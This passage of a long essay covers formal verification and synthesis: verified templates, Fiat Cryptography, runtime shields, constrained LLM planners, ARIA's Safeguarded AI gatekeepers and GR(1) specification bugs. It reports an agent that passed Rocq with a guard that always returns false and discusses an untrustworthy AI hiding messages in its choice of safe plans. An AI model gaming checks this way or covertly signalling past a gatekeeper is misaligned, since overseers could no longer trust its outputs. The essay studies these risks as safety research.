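Retrofitted proofs have another advantage if they apply to the compiled program. Agarwal's system proves code written in Rocq's own language, then translates it automatically into OCaml and runs it with separate networking software. The proof doesn't cover the translation, the OCaml compiler or the networking software, and the team had to fix a bug in the networking software before its benchmarks would run. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes the same limit in a program verified in Lean. In 105 million test runs, the program's own code had no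 memory errors, but the tests exposed two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

A proof about the binary does not require trusting the compiler, and it works whatever language the programmers used. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives these reasons for a project that has proved the behaviour of a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers and many laptops. But a new version of the compiler or a library produces a different binary, so at least part of the proof has to be redone.

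A team can combine the two approaches. It could design new code together with its proof, then prove that the compiled program behaves the same way. For old code, it could first try to prove the code as written, then redesign only the components where the proof stays stuck. Proofs may get stuck less often as models improve, because a stronger prover can handle a more awkward design. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, the models in Agarwal's comparison, were well behind the best models by late 2026.

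## Plans generated inside verified templates

Agarwal's agents wrote a new proof for every key-value store. A team that expects to need many similar programs can instead prove one general statement about all of them and then generate each program by filling in parameters. A verified template is a plan or program T with open parameters p, together with a side condition C and a theorem of this form:

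For every p, if C(p) holds, then T(p) satisfies the specification.

The theorem needs to be proved only once. After that, a planner can propose any p, and a checker only has to test C(p). The planner can be an untrusted language model, because an unsafe proposal fails the test. Sketches and grammars also leave parts of a program open, but they require a tool to verify each completed program, whereas the theorem covers in advance every completion that meets C. The method saves work only if C is much easier to test than the specification.

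### Two hundred checks and a trillion states

Suppose a canal has 20 locks, each with an upper and a lower gate. If both gates of a lock are open, water pours through. A controller has 40 Boolean variables, one for each gate, and therefore 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible states. The safety invariant is that no lock has both gates open, and about 3.5 billion of the states satisfy it.

The template allows two kinds of action. The planner may shut a gate at any time, and it may open a gate if the other gate of the same lock is shut. Shutting a gate never breaks the invariant. Opening one under this condition leaves that lock with a single open gate and doesn't affect the other 19. Every permitted action therefore preserves the invariant. By induction, so does a plan of any length, and the proof is just as short for 2,000 locks.

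Here p is the list of steps, and C(p) requires that the starting state satisfies the invariant and that whenever a step opens a gate, the opposite gate is shut. Once the starting state has passed, a 200-step plan needs at most 200 more checks, each on a single gate.

Comparing 200 checks with a trillion states overstates the template's advantage when the starting state is known and the plan is fixed, because anyone could simulate the 200 steps and look at the gates after each one without a template. The template saves work when the planner reacts to boats as they arrive. Verifying such a planner in advance means covering every state it might reach, up to a trillion of them, although a symbolic model checker would handle a canal this regular without listing them. If the planner is a large neural network, nobody can verify it that way. The template removes the need to analyse the planner, because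 the checker tests each step just before it happens and the theorem guarantees that no sequence of accepted steps breaks the invariant.

This theorem covers safety only. A planner that keeps every gate shut passes all its checks, and no boat ever moves.

### A safe plan that the template rejects

Suppose the lowest lock opens onto a tidal river. When the tide brings the river level with the canal, both gates can stand open for a few minutes without a rush of water. A plan could use that time to let through a boat too long for the lock, then shut one gate before the tide falls. This plan satisfies the requirement that matters, but the template rejects it because the invariant fails while both gates are open.

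The designer could add "tidal passage" as a single new action that starts and ends with the invariant true. Its proof would have to cover tide times, the speed of the boat and the chance that a gate jams, while the original proof needed only the positions of the gates. Alternatively, the designer could weaken the invariant to "no lock has both gates open unless the water levels are equal". Every old action then needs a new proof. Waiting, which was always safe before, also needs one because the tide can now break the invariant.

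### Two safe templates that share a reservoir

The canal's locks fill from a reservoir, which must keep at least 100 units of water for a nearby town. Two templates, both with valid proofs, move boats through the canal, one along the eastern branch and the other along the western branch. Each passage draws 30 units, so each template requires a level of at least 130 before a passage begins.

One day the level is 140 and a boat arrives on each branch. Both checkers read 140 and accept, both locks fill, and the level drops to 80. Neither proof contains a mistake, but each relies on the unstated assumption that nothing else draws water during the passage.

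A composition proof has to state that assumption and show that the other template does not violate it. Each plan can reserve its 30 units in the same indivisible step that checks the level. Only 110 units are then available to the second plan, so it waits. More generally, the proof must show that no action of one template can break a condition that another relies on while it runs. Fifty templates form 1,225 pairs, and adding another creates 50 more. Designers can avoid checking the pairs if all templates share one invariant and every action tests its condition and takes effect in a single step. One proof per action is then enough, regardless of the order in which the actions of different plans occur.

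Reservations can also stop traffic. If one plan has reserved the last of the water and is waiting for a lock, while another occupies that lock and is waiting for water, neither can continue. The town's water is still protected, but proving that boats eventually get through requires ruling out such cycles.

### Generating cryptographic code from one proof

Fiat Cryptography is probably the best-known verified template in everyday use. It generates arithmetic routines for encrypted connections. These routines multiply numbers of several hundred bits modulo a fixed prime. Since processors work with 32 or 64 bits at a time, programmers split each number into pieces called limbs. The best way to split a number depends on the prime and the processor, and experts used to write the code for each combination by hand.

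Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2020, *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic*) wrote the general algorithms in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, with the prime, the word size and the layout of the limbs as parameters. For the prime 2^127 − 1 on a 64-bit processor, three limbs have the weights 1, 2^43 and 2^85. Multiplying two such numbers produces terms with weights as high as 2^170. But 2^127 equals 1 modulo this prime, so the code can add the terms of weight 2^127 to those of weight 1, and the terms of weight 2^170 to those of weight 2^43, without division. The same method works for the prime 2^255 − 19, with the moved terms multiplied by 19.

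Once a user chooses the parameters, a verified compiler specializes the algorithm to them, leaving a straight sequence of additions and multiplications. It also computes the range of every intermediate value to find a word size that can hold it, which is part of the side condition.

In an earlier project that verified finished code, multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 needed 27 times as many assertions as multiplication modulo 2^127 − 1, even though the algorithm was the same. With the template, the second prime needs only new parameters. Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 primes and found it 1.25 to 10 times as fast as code built on GMP, a general library for large numbers. On the two most widely used curves, they compared it with handwritten code, measured in processor cycles:

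| Operation | Generated C code | Handwritten C code | Fastest handwritten assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve25519, scalar multiplication | 152,195 | 168,502 | 121,444 |
| P-256, point addition | 1,143 | 1,151 | about 550 |

The generated code is at least as fast as handwritten C but slower than the best assembly, by a factor of about two for P-256. Google adopted it for both curves in its cryptographic library, which Chrome and Android use. Google's developers generated a new version for one curve without consulting the tool's builders. A later presentation, *Fiat Cryptography*, estimates that probably more than 95 percent of browsers' encrypted web connections now run the generated code.

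The original template lacked a useful optimization for 2^255 − 19, where computing (19 × a) × b is faster than 19 × (a × b) because the multiplication by 19 then fits in 64 bits. The team first added this as a one-off change with its own proof, which cut the time from 174,637 cycles to 152,195, and later built a general form into the template. The theorem also covers only the steps up to the C code, not its compilation. When the team first ran its P-256 routine, the results were wrong because gcc had compiled the code incorrectly.

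Memory-safe programming languages apply the same idea to programs in general. The parameter is the whole text of the program, and the side condition is that it passes the compiler's checks. The theorem, which researchers have proved for simplified versions of several languages, is that such a program never uses invalid memory. Millions of programmers benefit from the proof without reading it. But the compiler has to reject some correct programs. In Rust, each piece of data has a single owner, which makes it awkward to write a list whose elements point both forwards and backwards. Rust programmers can put such code in a block marked "unsafe", but then they have to justify its safety themselves.

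### Shields computed by synthesis

In the canal example, a person chose the invariant. A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions while a system runs. Synthesis can compute one from a model and a safety specification by solving a safety game with the usual backward loop. The shield then allows any action that keeps the system within the winning region, so it blocks an action only if, according to the model, the system could no longer guarantee safety afterwards. If the model included the tide, a shield would allow the tidal passage.

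That flexibility requires solving the game once, and the canal's game again has up to a trillion states before the tide is added. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) tackles this computation for vehicles with limits on quantities such as speed and acceleration. Its two optimised algorithms heavily outperformed the basic one in tests with a limit of 60 seconds per shield. Using a shield afterwards is fast. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), which covers systems whose actions have random outcomes, reports an average of less than 4 milliseconds per query in its slowest setting. Storage can be a problem on small devices, so the tool described in *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) compresses shields to fit them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) points out that many enforcement methods act only at fixed time steps, which leaves a gap for machines that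 may need a correction between steps.

### Confining a language model's plans

Language models write plausible plans for household robots, but they often fail because the robot tries to put a plate into a closed dishwasher or pick something up with its hands full. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) prevents these failures by restricting what the model can write. One automaton enforces the spelling and format of each action. A second tracks the state of the household, including what the robot is holding and which containers are open. As the model writes, the system excludes every continuation that cannot lead to a valid plan and favours those more likely to lead to one.

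For a typical task, a single automaton for both kinds of rule would need about 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory, while the two separate automata need 57,000 states and 1.6 gigabytes. The separation works because each action has only one permitted spelling, so the household rules depend only on which action the model has chosen. Constraints that interact through so little information are much easier to combine. The canal's two templates had to interact through more because they shared a reservoir.

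The team tested the method with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on two simulated household benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of plans that reached their goal and the percentage that ran to the end.

| Method | VirtualHome, goal reached | VirtualHome, ran to the end | BEHAVIOR, goal reached | BEHAVIOR, ran to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21.3 | 23.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Model with format rules only | 1.4 | 97.3 | 12 | 20 |
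| Search through the automaton, no model | 83.8 | 93.1 | 31 | 77 |
| Full system | 90.4 | 97.7 | 34 | 89 |

On VirtualHome, the model with format rules alone tended to write the shortest acceptable plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. A search without any language model did nearly as well there as the full system, so most of the improvement came from the rules. BEHAVIOR was harder partly because its task descriptions contain only 24 percent of the conditions that the automaton needs, compared with 82 percent for VirtualHome. The team supplied the rest from a public catalogue of objects and a few general rules, which rejected 17 percent of the benchmark's own reference plans. When the rules leave no acceptable plan, the system falls back to checking only the format, and the household guarantee no longer applies.

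On a real robot arm, all 60 plans satisfied the rules and 51 succeeded. The other nine failed because the robot misperceived or failed to grasp an object. The guarantee also depends on the camera, since the automaton starts from the robot's estimate of the scene. *SENTINEL* (2025), an evaluation of robot agents, likewise attributes many failures to execution rather than to the plan, even when the model was given its safety rules in temporal logic.

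Software agents can work within similar limits. In *SPA* (2026), an agent writes its whole plan in a small language with steps for reading, extracting, branching, repeating, acting and reporting. Each step has labels for how confidential and how trustworthy its data are, so a checker can determine before the plan runs whether, for example, private data could reach a public destination. To make this decidable, the language forbids arbitrary calculations in conditions and in the arguments passed to tools. *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees* (2026) confines an agent to a graph of permitted states and actions. The graph guarantees that the agent never trains on its test data and stops within a time limit, but not that it produces a good grammar.

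### Proposals to make advanced AI safe this way

Several proposals would extend this approach to AI systems far more capable than a household planner. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues asked whether AI could have a correct-by-construction design process, with systems such as self-driving cars in mind. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went further in *Provably safe systems*. Seshia later joined them and 14 others in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). Its three components are a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that checks the AI's outputs against both.

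Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) explains how this might work without a proof about the AI model itself. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system, with a simpler controller as backup. The checker tests only whether the backup could still bring the system to safety a couple of steps ahead. If not, the backup takes over. This design is more permissive than a fixed invariant. It could allow the tidal passage as long as the backup still had time to shut a gate.

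In a comment on Ammann's essay, Omohundro describes a stricter "gatekeeper" for the same purpose. A powerful AI may use any reasoning to find a solution, but it must submit a proof with each one, and the gatekeeper lets the solution affect the world only if the proof is valid. The gatekeeper is more flexible than a template because the AI can use an argument that nobody prepared in advance, but every solution needs its own proof.

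The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and aimed to demonstrate such gatekeepers in areas like energy and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind them. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had cancelled the programme's machine-learning part because Dalrymple expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

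Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that the £18 million set aside for training models has gone to tools for modelling and proof. She also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, with £22 million between them, to test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on code in millions of Android devices. These goals are useful, but they are closer to verifying ordinary software than to the original plan of placing a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world.

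### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that people who have a world model, a specification and a verifier have only "moved [the problem] around a bit" rather than solved it. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that there are no near-complete sets of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry and biology, and that even with such rules nobody could measure a real situation accurately enough.

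Ammann replies that an imprecise model can still support a guarantee. For example, a proof may only need the model to establish that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup if they diverge. She accepts that this suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because nobody knows how to specify safety for natural language. Hatfield-Dodds commented that it was "risible" to claim that such cautious models could be both correct and informative enough to be useful, and asked for a demonstration.

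Tegmark and Omohundro suggested that synthesis machines should produce only DNA that is provably safe. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence harmless to people would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the machine needs to prove only that a sequence is on a list approved by a safety board. This answers the objection, since checking a list is trivial, but the board still has to decide what is safe, and a researcher with a harmless new sequence has to wait for approval. Ammann instead proposes ruling out any sequence whose proteins might help a virus enter human cells, which she acknowledges would also exclude some useful gene therapies.

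An untrustworthy AI could also send a hidden message through its choice among many safe plans. In the canal, for instance, it could encode information in the order it opens the gates. Ammann suggests accepting only solutions that are provably unique, so that the AI can only give the one correct answer or refuse. This would prevent almost any hidden message, but it would also rule out most ordinary planning, where many plans are acceptable. She also mentions a looser version that limits how much information the AI's choice can carry.

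Hatfield-Dodds's other main objection is economic. He doubts that explicit, verified software can outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using unverified systems for those tasks. Ammann answers that many narrow applications, all produced by the same general process, could together cover a lot.

### Does the method keep up with better planners?

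Checking that a lock's opposite gate is shut takes the same time whichever planner proposes opening the other one. A more capable planner may propose more and longer plans, but the number of checks grows only in proportion, and a computer does the checking. Erbsen and colleagues similarly found that their effort grew with the number and complexity of the algorithms rather than with the number of uses. Yidou-Weng and colleagues moved their system to two newer language models by changing about 40 lines of code for each, without training anything. Keeping the checks simple in this way is an advantage if post hoc verification becomes harder as AI systems become more complicated.

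But inside the automata, the newer models barely improved the plans. Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B reached the goal on 21, 51 and 48 percent of the VirtualHome tasks on their own, and all three reached about 90 percent inside the automata. On BEHAVIOR, OpenAI's older o1-preview reached the goal in 81 percent of tasks without any constraints, compared with 34 percent for Llama 3 8B with them. Nobody tested o1-preview inside the automata, so it's unclear how much the constraints would have held it back, but a user with a strong planner might prefer to do without them.

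A template that forbids using the tide doesn't restrict a weak planner, which would never find such a plan, but a strong planner might find a tidal passage, or something cleverer, every day. As planners improve, more of their best plans are likely to fall outside the library. The operator then has to give up those plans, allow them without a proof, or prove a new template and its interactions with the existing ones. Google faced this choice with P-256 and kept the faster, unverified assembly code as an option for servers where performance is critical.

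Better AI also makes new proofs easier. Ammann notes that the effort of proving software correct has historically scaled poorly with system size, and expects AI tools to change this. Claude's proofs for 123 libraries suggest that this change has already happened for some properties. The template library could then grow about as fast as planners find reasons to extend it. But the proof is only part of the work. For the tidal passage, someone also has to model the tide and decide how much flow is acceptable, and an error in either would undermine even a perfect proof.

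No library of templates can be complete, according to a theorem by Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They call a system safe if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people accept that it is safe. Consider a program that queries such a system about whether the program itself always halts, and loops forever if the answer is yes. A safe system can never answer yes, because that would make its answer false. The program therefore halts, and anyone who accepts that the system is safe can prove it, but the system cannot give that answer. Similarly, Panigrahy and Sharan prove that a safe and trusted planner always fails to solve some planning problem that a person can provably solve.

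The examples are contrived, and the theorem doesn't establish how often a useful plan would be out of reach. People could also build a stronger system that takes the first one's safety as an axiom and so solves the first example. But if they trust the stronger system too, the same argument produces a new example that it cannot solve.

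## The cost of writing the specification and its assumptions

A mistake in the specification does more damage when an algorithm writes the implementation. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a method that finds the largest number in an array of natural numbers. Its specification requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. The handwritten method satisfies this specification, so the verifier accepts it, and it correctly returns 5 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. But the specification would also allow a method that returns 100 for that array, and a synthesis algorithm could produce one.

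In post hoc verification this gap is fairly harmless, because the code returns the maximum whatever the specification omits. It matters only when someone verifies another method that relies on the result being an element of the array. The verifier reasons about the call from the specification rather than the code, so the proof fails and reveals the missing clause. A synthesis tool given the same specification could construct a program that adds up all the elements. This program would be correct by construction, since a sum of natural numbers is at least as large as each of them, but it would return 14 instead of the maximum.

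A programmer asked for the "largest" value would never write a sum, but for synthesis, somebody has to put that knowledge into the formulas. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023) followed 20 students who spent a semester writing specifications for robots and traffic lights in the synthesis tool Spectra. One of the ten teams wrote that it had to be "very accurate in describing what we do not want to happen". Ma’ayan and Maoz also note that people can write and examine properties for verification one at a time, but have to consider all the properties in a synthesis specification together.

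### Winning by breaking an assumption

A GR(1) specification, the restricted form described earlier, requires the system to meet its guarantees if the environment satisfies its assumptions. This requirement is a logical implication, so it also holds when the assumptions are false. A controller can therefore satisfy the specification by making the assumptions fail.

This happened to Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*. Their forklift had to keep delivering cargo between stations, and a sensor told it whether it was at one. An early version of the specification contained two assumptions about this sensor:

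- □(stop → (station ↔ ○station)). While the forklift stands still, the reading does not change.
- □(forward → ◇¬station). If the forklift drives forward, it eventually leaves the station.

Although both assumptions seem reasonable, the real forklift sometimes stopped and never moved again. The controller drove forward at a station, and if the sensor still detected the station at the next step, it stopped for good. The first assumption requires the reading to stay on for as long as the forklift stands still, but the second requires it to go off at some point because the forklift once drove forward. No environment can satisfy both, so the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true and the forklift never has to deliver anything.

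The second formula is subtly wrong because it requires the forklift to leave the station after a single step of driving, even if it stops immediately afterwards. The weaker assumption □(forward → ◇(¬station ∨ stop)) is also satisfied if the forklift stops, so the trick no longer works.

Maoz and Ringert found the cause because their tool labelled each of the controller's transitions with its purpose, and one possible purpose was to prevent the environment from meeting an assumption. That controller had 80 states, but the final ones had about 3,000, too many to inspect by hand.

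*Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a similar case with two robots. The controller moves one robot back and forth between two corners of a grid. The second robot may not enter the first one's cell. The specification assumes that when the robots are next to each other, the second eventually moves if the first doesn't. From some positions the controller can force this assumption to fail, presumably by blocking the second robot's only way out. Waiving the assumption when the robot is in the top row solves the problem.

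### Detecting the flaw

A specification is well-separated if the system can never force the environment to break an assumption. Uri Klein and Amir Pnueli introduced the term in 2010, along with a test for the property. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) use a later version of it in *Realizability Is Not Enough*. The test keeps the assumptions, removes all the system's rules, and gives the system a goal that nothing can satisfy, □◇false. An ordinary GR(1) algorithm then solves the resulting game. Since the system cannot reach its goal, it can win only by making an assumption fail. If it can win from at least one state that can occur, the specification is not well-separated. The forklift would win by driving forward at a station and then stopping.

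The test is as fast as ordinary GR(1) synthesis, but it ignores the system's own rules, so it can also flag a strategy that those rules would forbid.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, tested 79 specifications and concluded that the flaw is common. Their tools compute a strategy that forces the environment to break its assumptions, and they identify a smallest set of assumptions responsible for it. In the students' project, six of the ten teams ran into the problem. Many noticed it only after watching a controller behave strangely for some time, because synthesis had succeeded.

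One of these teams had assumed that a robot's engine fault would disappear in the same step that the robot reached its base. But the environment sets its signals before the robot moves, so the fault signal cannot depend on that move. A robot with a faulty engine could therefore break the assumption by driving to its base. The team fixed this by letting the fault disappear one step later. Another team got less help from the tools, because the strategy Spectra computed for it had more than 150 states and the team found it "quite impossible to follow".

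*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) changes the synthesis algorithm instead of the specification. Its controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when that would be an easy way to win. The forklift can then no longer win this way, and nobody has to find the faulty formula. But some specifications have no such controller, and whoever wrote them still has to find the mistake.

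Even a controller that breaks no assumptions may never finish its task. Conner and colleagues synthesise supervisors that choose a robot's next action whenever the previous one reports success or failure. They compared several ways of specifying what happens when an action fails and the robot tries again, using a coffee maker, a river-crossing puzzle, a mobile robot and a quadcopter. Some of the specifications were realizable but produced controllers that could get stuck in a cycle and never reach the goal. Only one formulation produced usable controllers in all six comparisons within the time allowed. Their software therefore searches every finished controller for deadlocks and inescapable cycles, and does not install it on the robot if it finds any. Although synthesis was meant to make checking the result unnecessary, this check is needed because the specification itself allows these faults.

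### A store that refuses every write

Language-model agents also find such loopholes. In the experiments in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, agents wrote key-value stores together with their proofs. One agent's store had to test a condition, called a guard, before applying a write, and the agent wrote a guard that always returned false. The store therefore could not store anything, but the proof assistant Rocq accepted the code and the proof.

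The specification was the team's version of causal consistency, under which nobody may see an update without everything it depended on. A store that never applies any updates satisfies this specification, just as an arbiter that never grants the bus satisfies its own. Such solutions are typical when a specification contains only safety properties. Adding a liveness guarantee that the store eventually applies every write would rule this one out. But no store can guarantee that if the network loses messages, so the specification would also need an assumption about the network.

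The agent got this far because the team had switched off its system's audit, which rejects trivial solutions. With the audit on, 20 of 21 runs produced an acceptable store, compared with 7 of 21 when it was off, counting only stores that passed an audit afterwards. Some of the other 14 runs may have run out of time or money rather than ending in a vacuous solution. The audit made no difference on the 189 small programming tasks in the same study.

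A specification can also contain parts that have no effect. Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, found that such parts are common in published GR(1) specifications. Removing them can make synthesis much faster. They are also worth reviewing, because an engineer who wrote a guarantee presumably expected it to have some effect.

### Translating requirements with language models

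*Natural Synthesis* examines whether a language model could take over the work of writing the formulas. The researchers wrote English descriptions of 57 hardware designs, had Gemini 3.1 Pro translate them into the format of the synthesis competition, and tested whether each translation was logically equivalent to the competition's own specification. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Result of the translation | Number out of 57 |
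|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 9.3 |
| Proved not equivalent | 8.7 |
| Invalid syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Undecided after 30 minutes | 26.3 |

Gemini's translations may be better than this table suggests. The team chose the largest version of each design, and the equivalence test timed out for nearly half of them. Of the translations the test could decide, about half were equivalent.

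A translation that differs from the reference may still be a fair reading of the English. One description allows a detector to signal that all its clients have finished only after every client has finished "since the last time" it sent the signal. Suppose all the clients finish at the same step and the detector signals at that step. If "since" includes that step, the detector may signal again at the next one, even if no client has finished anything new. The reference specification starts counting one step later, so it forbids the second signal. An engineer could reasonably write either formula, but an equivalence test against the reference would reject one of them.

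The team then had Gemini design some circuits from its own translation and others directly from the English. A model checker compared the circuits with both the reference and the translation.

| Circuit designed from | Proved to meet the reference | Proved to meet the translation |
|---|---|---|
| The translation | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| The English description | 31.7 | 30.7 |

Far more circuits than translations were provably correct. One reason is that Gemini often designed correct circuits despite mistakes in its own formulas, including invalid syntax that a symbolic tool would have rejected. The team gave it the first version of each translation, errors included, because repairing the syntax sometimes changed the meaning. A language model can therefore make up for some errors in a specification, as a human designer would, by using general knowledge of what a detector is for.

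But nobody can rely on that good sense without checking the circuit against a reference, and in practice there would be no reference. Of the 33.7 circuits proved to meet the translation, only 25.7 were also proved to meet the reference. The other eight either violated the reference or were too hard to check against it. An engineer with only the translation would have received a valid proof for all eight. Gemini solved about 38 of the 57 designs when it started from the formal specifications, and about seven or eight fewer when it started from English.

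In *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), Nair, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications in the proof assistant Lean for 350 small, ordinary programming tasks, using four different procedures. Depending on the procedure, Lean accepted between 85 and 96 percent of attempts as well-formed on the 189 tasks from the benchmark VERINA, and between 69 and 90 percent on the other 161. A well-formed specification can still describe the wrong program.

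Nair and colleagues could not measure how often that happened. They ran the specifications against examples of right and wrong outputs, and 469 did not pass, but in 357 of these cases the testing software itself had reported an error.

One of their cases is a reminder that references need checking too. The task was to compute the area of a triangle from its base a and height h. GPT-5.6's specification required the result a·h/2 whenever neither number is negative. The benchmark's reference, written out, has the form

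a = 0 → (result = 0 ∧ (a ≠ 0 → 2·result/a = h)).

Its author evidently wanted separate cases for a = 0 and a ≠ 0. With the brackets in this position, the whole condition applies only when a is 0. For a triangle with base 2 and height 3, the reference therefore accepts any area, including 999. A comparison with this reference would count the model's better specification as a failure.

### Testing a specification

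People can strengthen a weak specification by testing it with examples. Huang and colleagues test a specification for finding the largest number in an array against four wrong answers: 14, 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for an empty array, where the program returns −1. The original specification rejects only the 3. Requiring the result to be an element of the array also excludes 14 and 100. The 99 still passes, which shows that the specification doesn't cover the empty array.

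Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, apply the same idea to specifications that a language model writes from English. Their system splits the description into individual requirements and creates tests for each. If a test fails, the system revises only the clause that belongs to that requirement. In one example, the task is to find the most frequent element of a list. Both elements of [1, 2] occur once, and the first specification accepted 2 although the tie-breaking rule excluded it. The failed test showed that the specification lacked this rule. Once a specification passes all its tests, a language model looks for further examples that might expose errors in it.

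With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6 percent on VERINA's specification tasks. Across the models tested, it improved on the benchmark's own methods by up to 31.8 percentage points. These gains are large, and Opus 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so the remaining errors on tasks of this size may soon disappear. But the tasks are small. A list function has one input and one output, and a few examples can show most of what it should do, whereas a bus arbiter's behaviour extends over infinitely many steps.

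The examples also need a source. Huang and colleagues run the existing program to get the right outputs, then change them to get wrong ones. This suits post hoc verification, where the program already exists and provides a second description of what its author wanted. Ye and colleagues also label the outputs with a reference program, which a language model writes if none exists. Relying on a program is harder to justify in synthesis. If a trustworthy program already exists, there is less need to synthesise another, and if a language model has just written one, its mistakes will end up in the tests. People can label examples themselves, but then they have to think of the awkward cases.

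Tests can also miss half of a specification. Nair and colleagues deliberately wrote a specification whose condition on the inputs was impossible to meet. It classified every example output correctly but accepted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. Any program would satisfy it, so a synthesiser could return one that does nothing.

Developers usually test controllers by running them. All ten student teams reported bugs in realizable specifications that they had initially considered correct, including some that were well-separated. Most teams connected the controller to a random simulation of its surroundings and watched what it did. One team had believed that everything worked and carried on building, because certain problems appeared only once in many runs. Formal methods were supposed to overcome this weakness of testing. The students no longer had to look for bugs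 in the controller, but they still relied on much the same kind of testing to find bugs in the specification.

### Contradictions found before anyone builds

Synthesis also gives something back for all this work, because it exposes conflicts that people would struggle to see. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) contains a small example in which the environment controls a signal called "clear" and the system controls "grant" and "valid". Three of the guarantees are:

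- □(clear → ¬valid)
- □((clear ∨ grant) → ○¬grant)
- □◇(grant ∧ valid)

The specification is unrealizable. If the environment keeps "clear" on forever, "valid" must stay off, and the third guarantee fails. To rule this out, the designer has to assume that "clear" is infinitely often off for two steps in a row. Assuming only that it is off infinitely often isn't enough, because the environment can still switch it on at every other step. The first guarantee then keeps "valid" off whenever "clear" is on, and the second keeps "grant" off in the steps between, because "clear" was on one step earlier, so "valid" and "grant" are never on together.

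A realizability check finds this instantly, but a team that plans to design its circuit by hand and verify it afterwards can run the same check and get the same warning.

Finding the cause of a conflict can take a long time. About 12 percent of the specifications that the students saved were unrealizable, and about a tenth of their discussions concerned this problem. Spectra can extract an unrealizable core, a small set of guarantees that conflict even without the others. This worked very well for one team, whose traffic lights could not guarantee that cars would eventually cross the junction. The team found from the core that this was because the fog might never lift. But another team got a core of 14 statements from all over its specification, and each check took at least half an hour, so it went back to disabling paragraphs one by one.

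Maoz and Ringert had similar trouble with the forklift. After they added a signal that confirms when the fork has finished moving, the specification became unrealizable. The tool's explanation was a winning strategy for the environment with 3,735 states. Working through it by hand, they eventually found that the environment was confirming the same lift twice. The first confirmation recorded that the forklift was carrying cargo, and the second immediately erased the record.

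The usual repair for an unrealizable specification is to add an assumption, and software can now suggest one. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications*, by Maoz, Ringert and Shalom, presents two algorithms for this. The first can offer many different repairs but sometimes finds none, while the second always finds a repair but offers only one. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes two problems with added assumptions. If the system can falsify an assumption, it can satisfy the specification vacuously. A formula can also look like an assumption about the environment but actually restrict the system. An algorithm can test for both problems, but not for whether the assumption is true of the real environment, so users may be tempted to accept a false assumption because it removes the error message.

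### Costs that verification shares

Post hoc verification also needs a specification, so much of the work described here would be necessary either way. In both cases, somebody has to decide what "since the last time" means. The misplaced brackets in the triangle specification would let a verifier approve a wrong program, just as they would let a synthesiser construct one. Verification also depends on assumptions about the environment, and a proof that relies on a false assumption is equally worthless.

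A specification for synthesis must also exclude bad implementations that no competent person would write. A forklift programmer would not make the robot stop forever, so a specification that allows this does no harm if people write the code. Synthesis also requires the whole specification at once, because the tool has only the formulas to work from. A team that verifies can prove mutual exclusion today and leave the other properties for later, or never formalise them and rely on the designer.

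This difference depends less on whether the method is called synthesis or verification than on who writes the implementation. The store that refused every write came from an agent that kept revising its code and proof until Rocq accepted them. A team that verifies a language model's code after it is written faces a similar risk if the model works towards passing the verifier. As models write more of the code, specifications for post hoc verification will need to be as complete as those for synthesis, unless the models also follow the original requirements.

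Supporters of synthesis can argue that writing a specification carefully is worth the effort because it is much shorter than the program it replaces, but the evidence is mixed. One student team estimated that 20 or 30 lines of specification could replace hundreds of lines of ordinary code. Typical specifications in the class were longer, at 47 lines for a robot that travels from one place to another and about 200 for the traffic junction. Another team thought that ordinary programming would have been much easier for every task except the junction, where almost every requirement depended on what the environment did. The detector for 27 clients needs about as many lines in the competition's format as in the hardware language Verilog.

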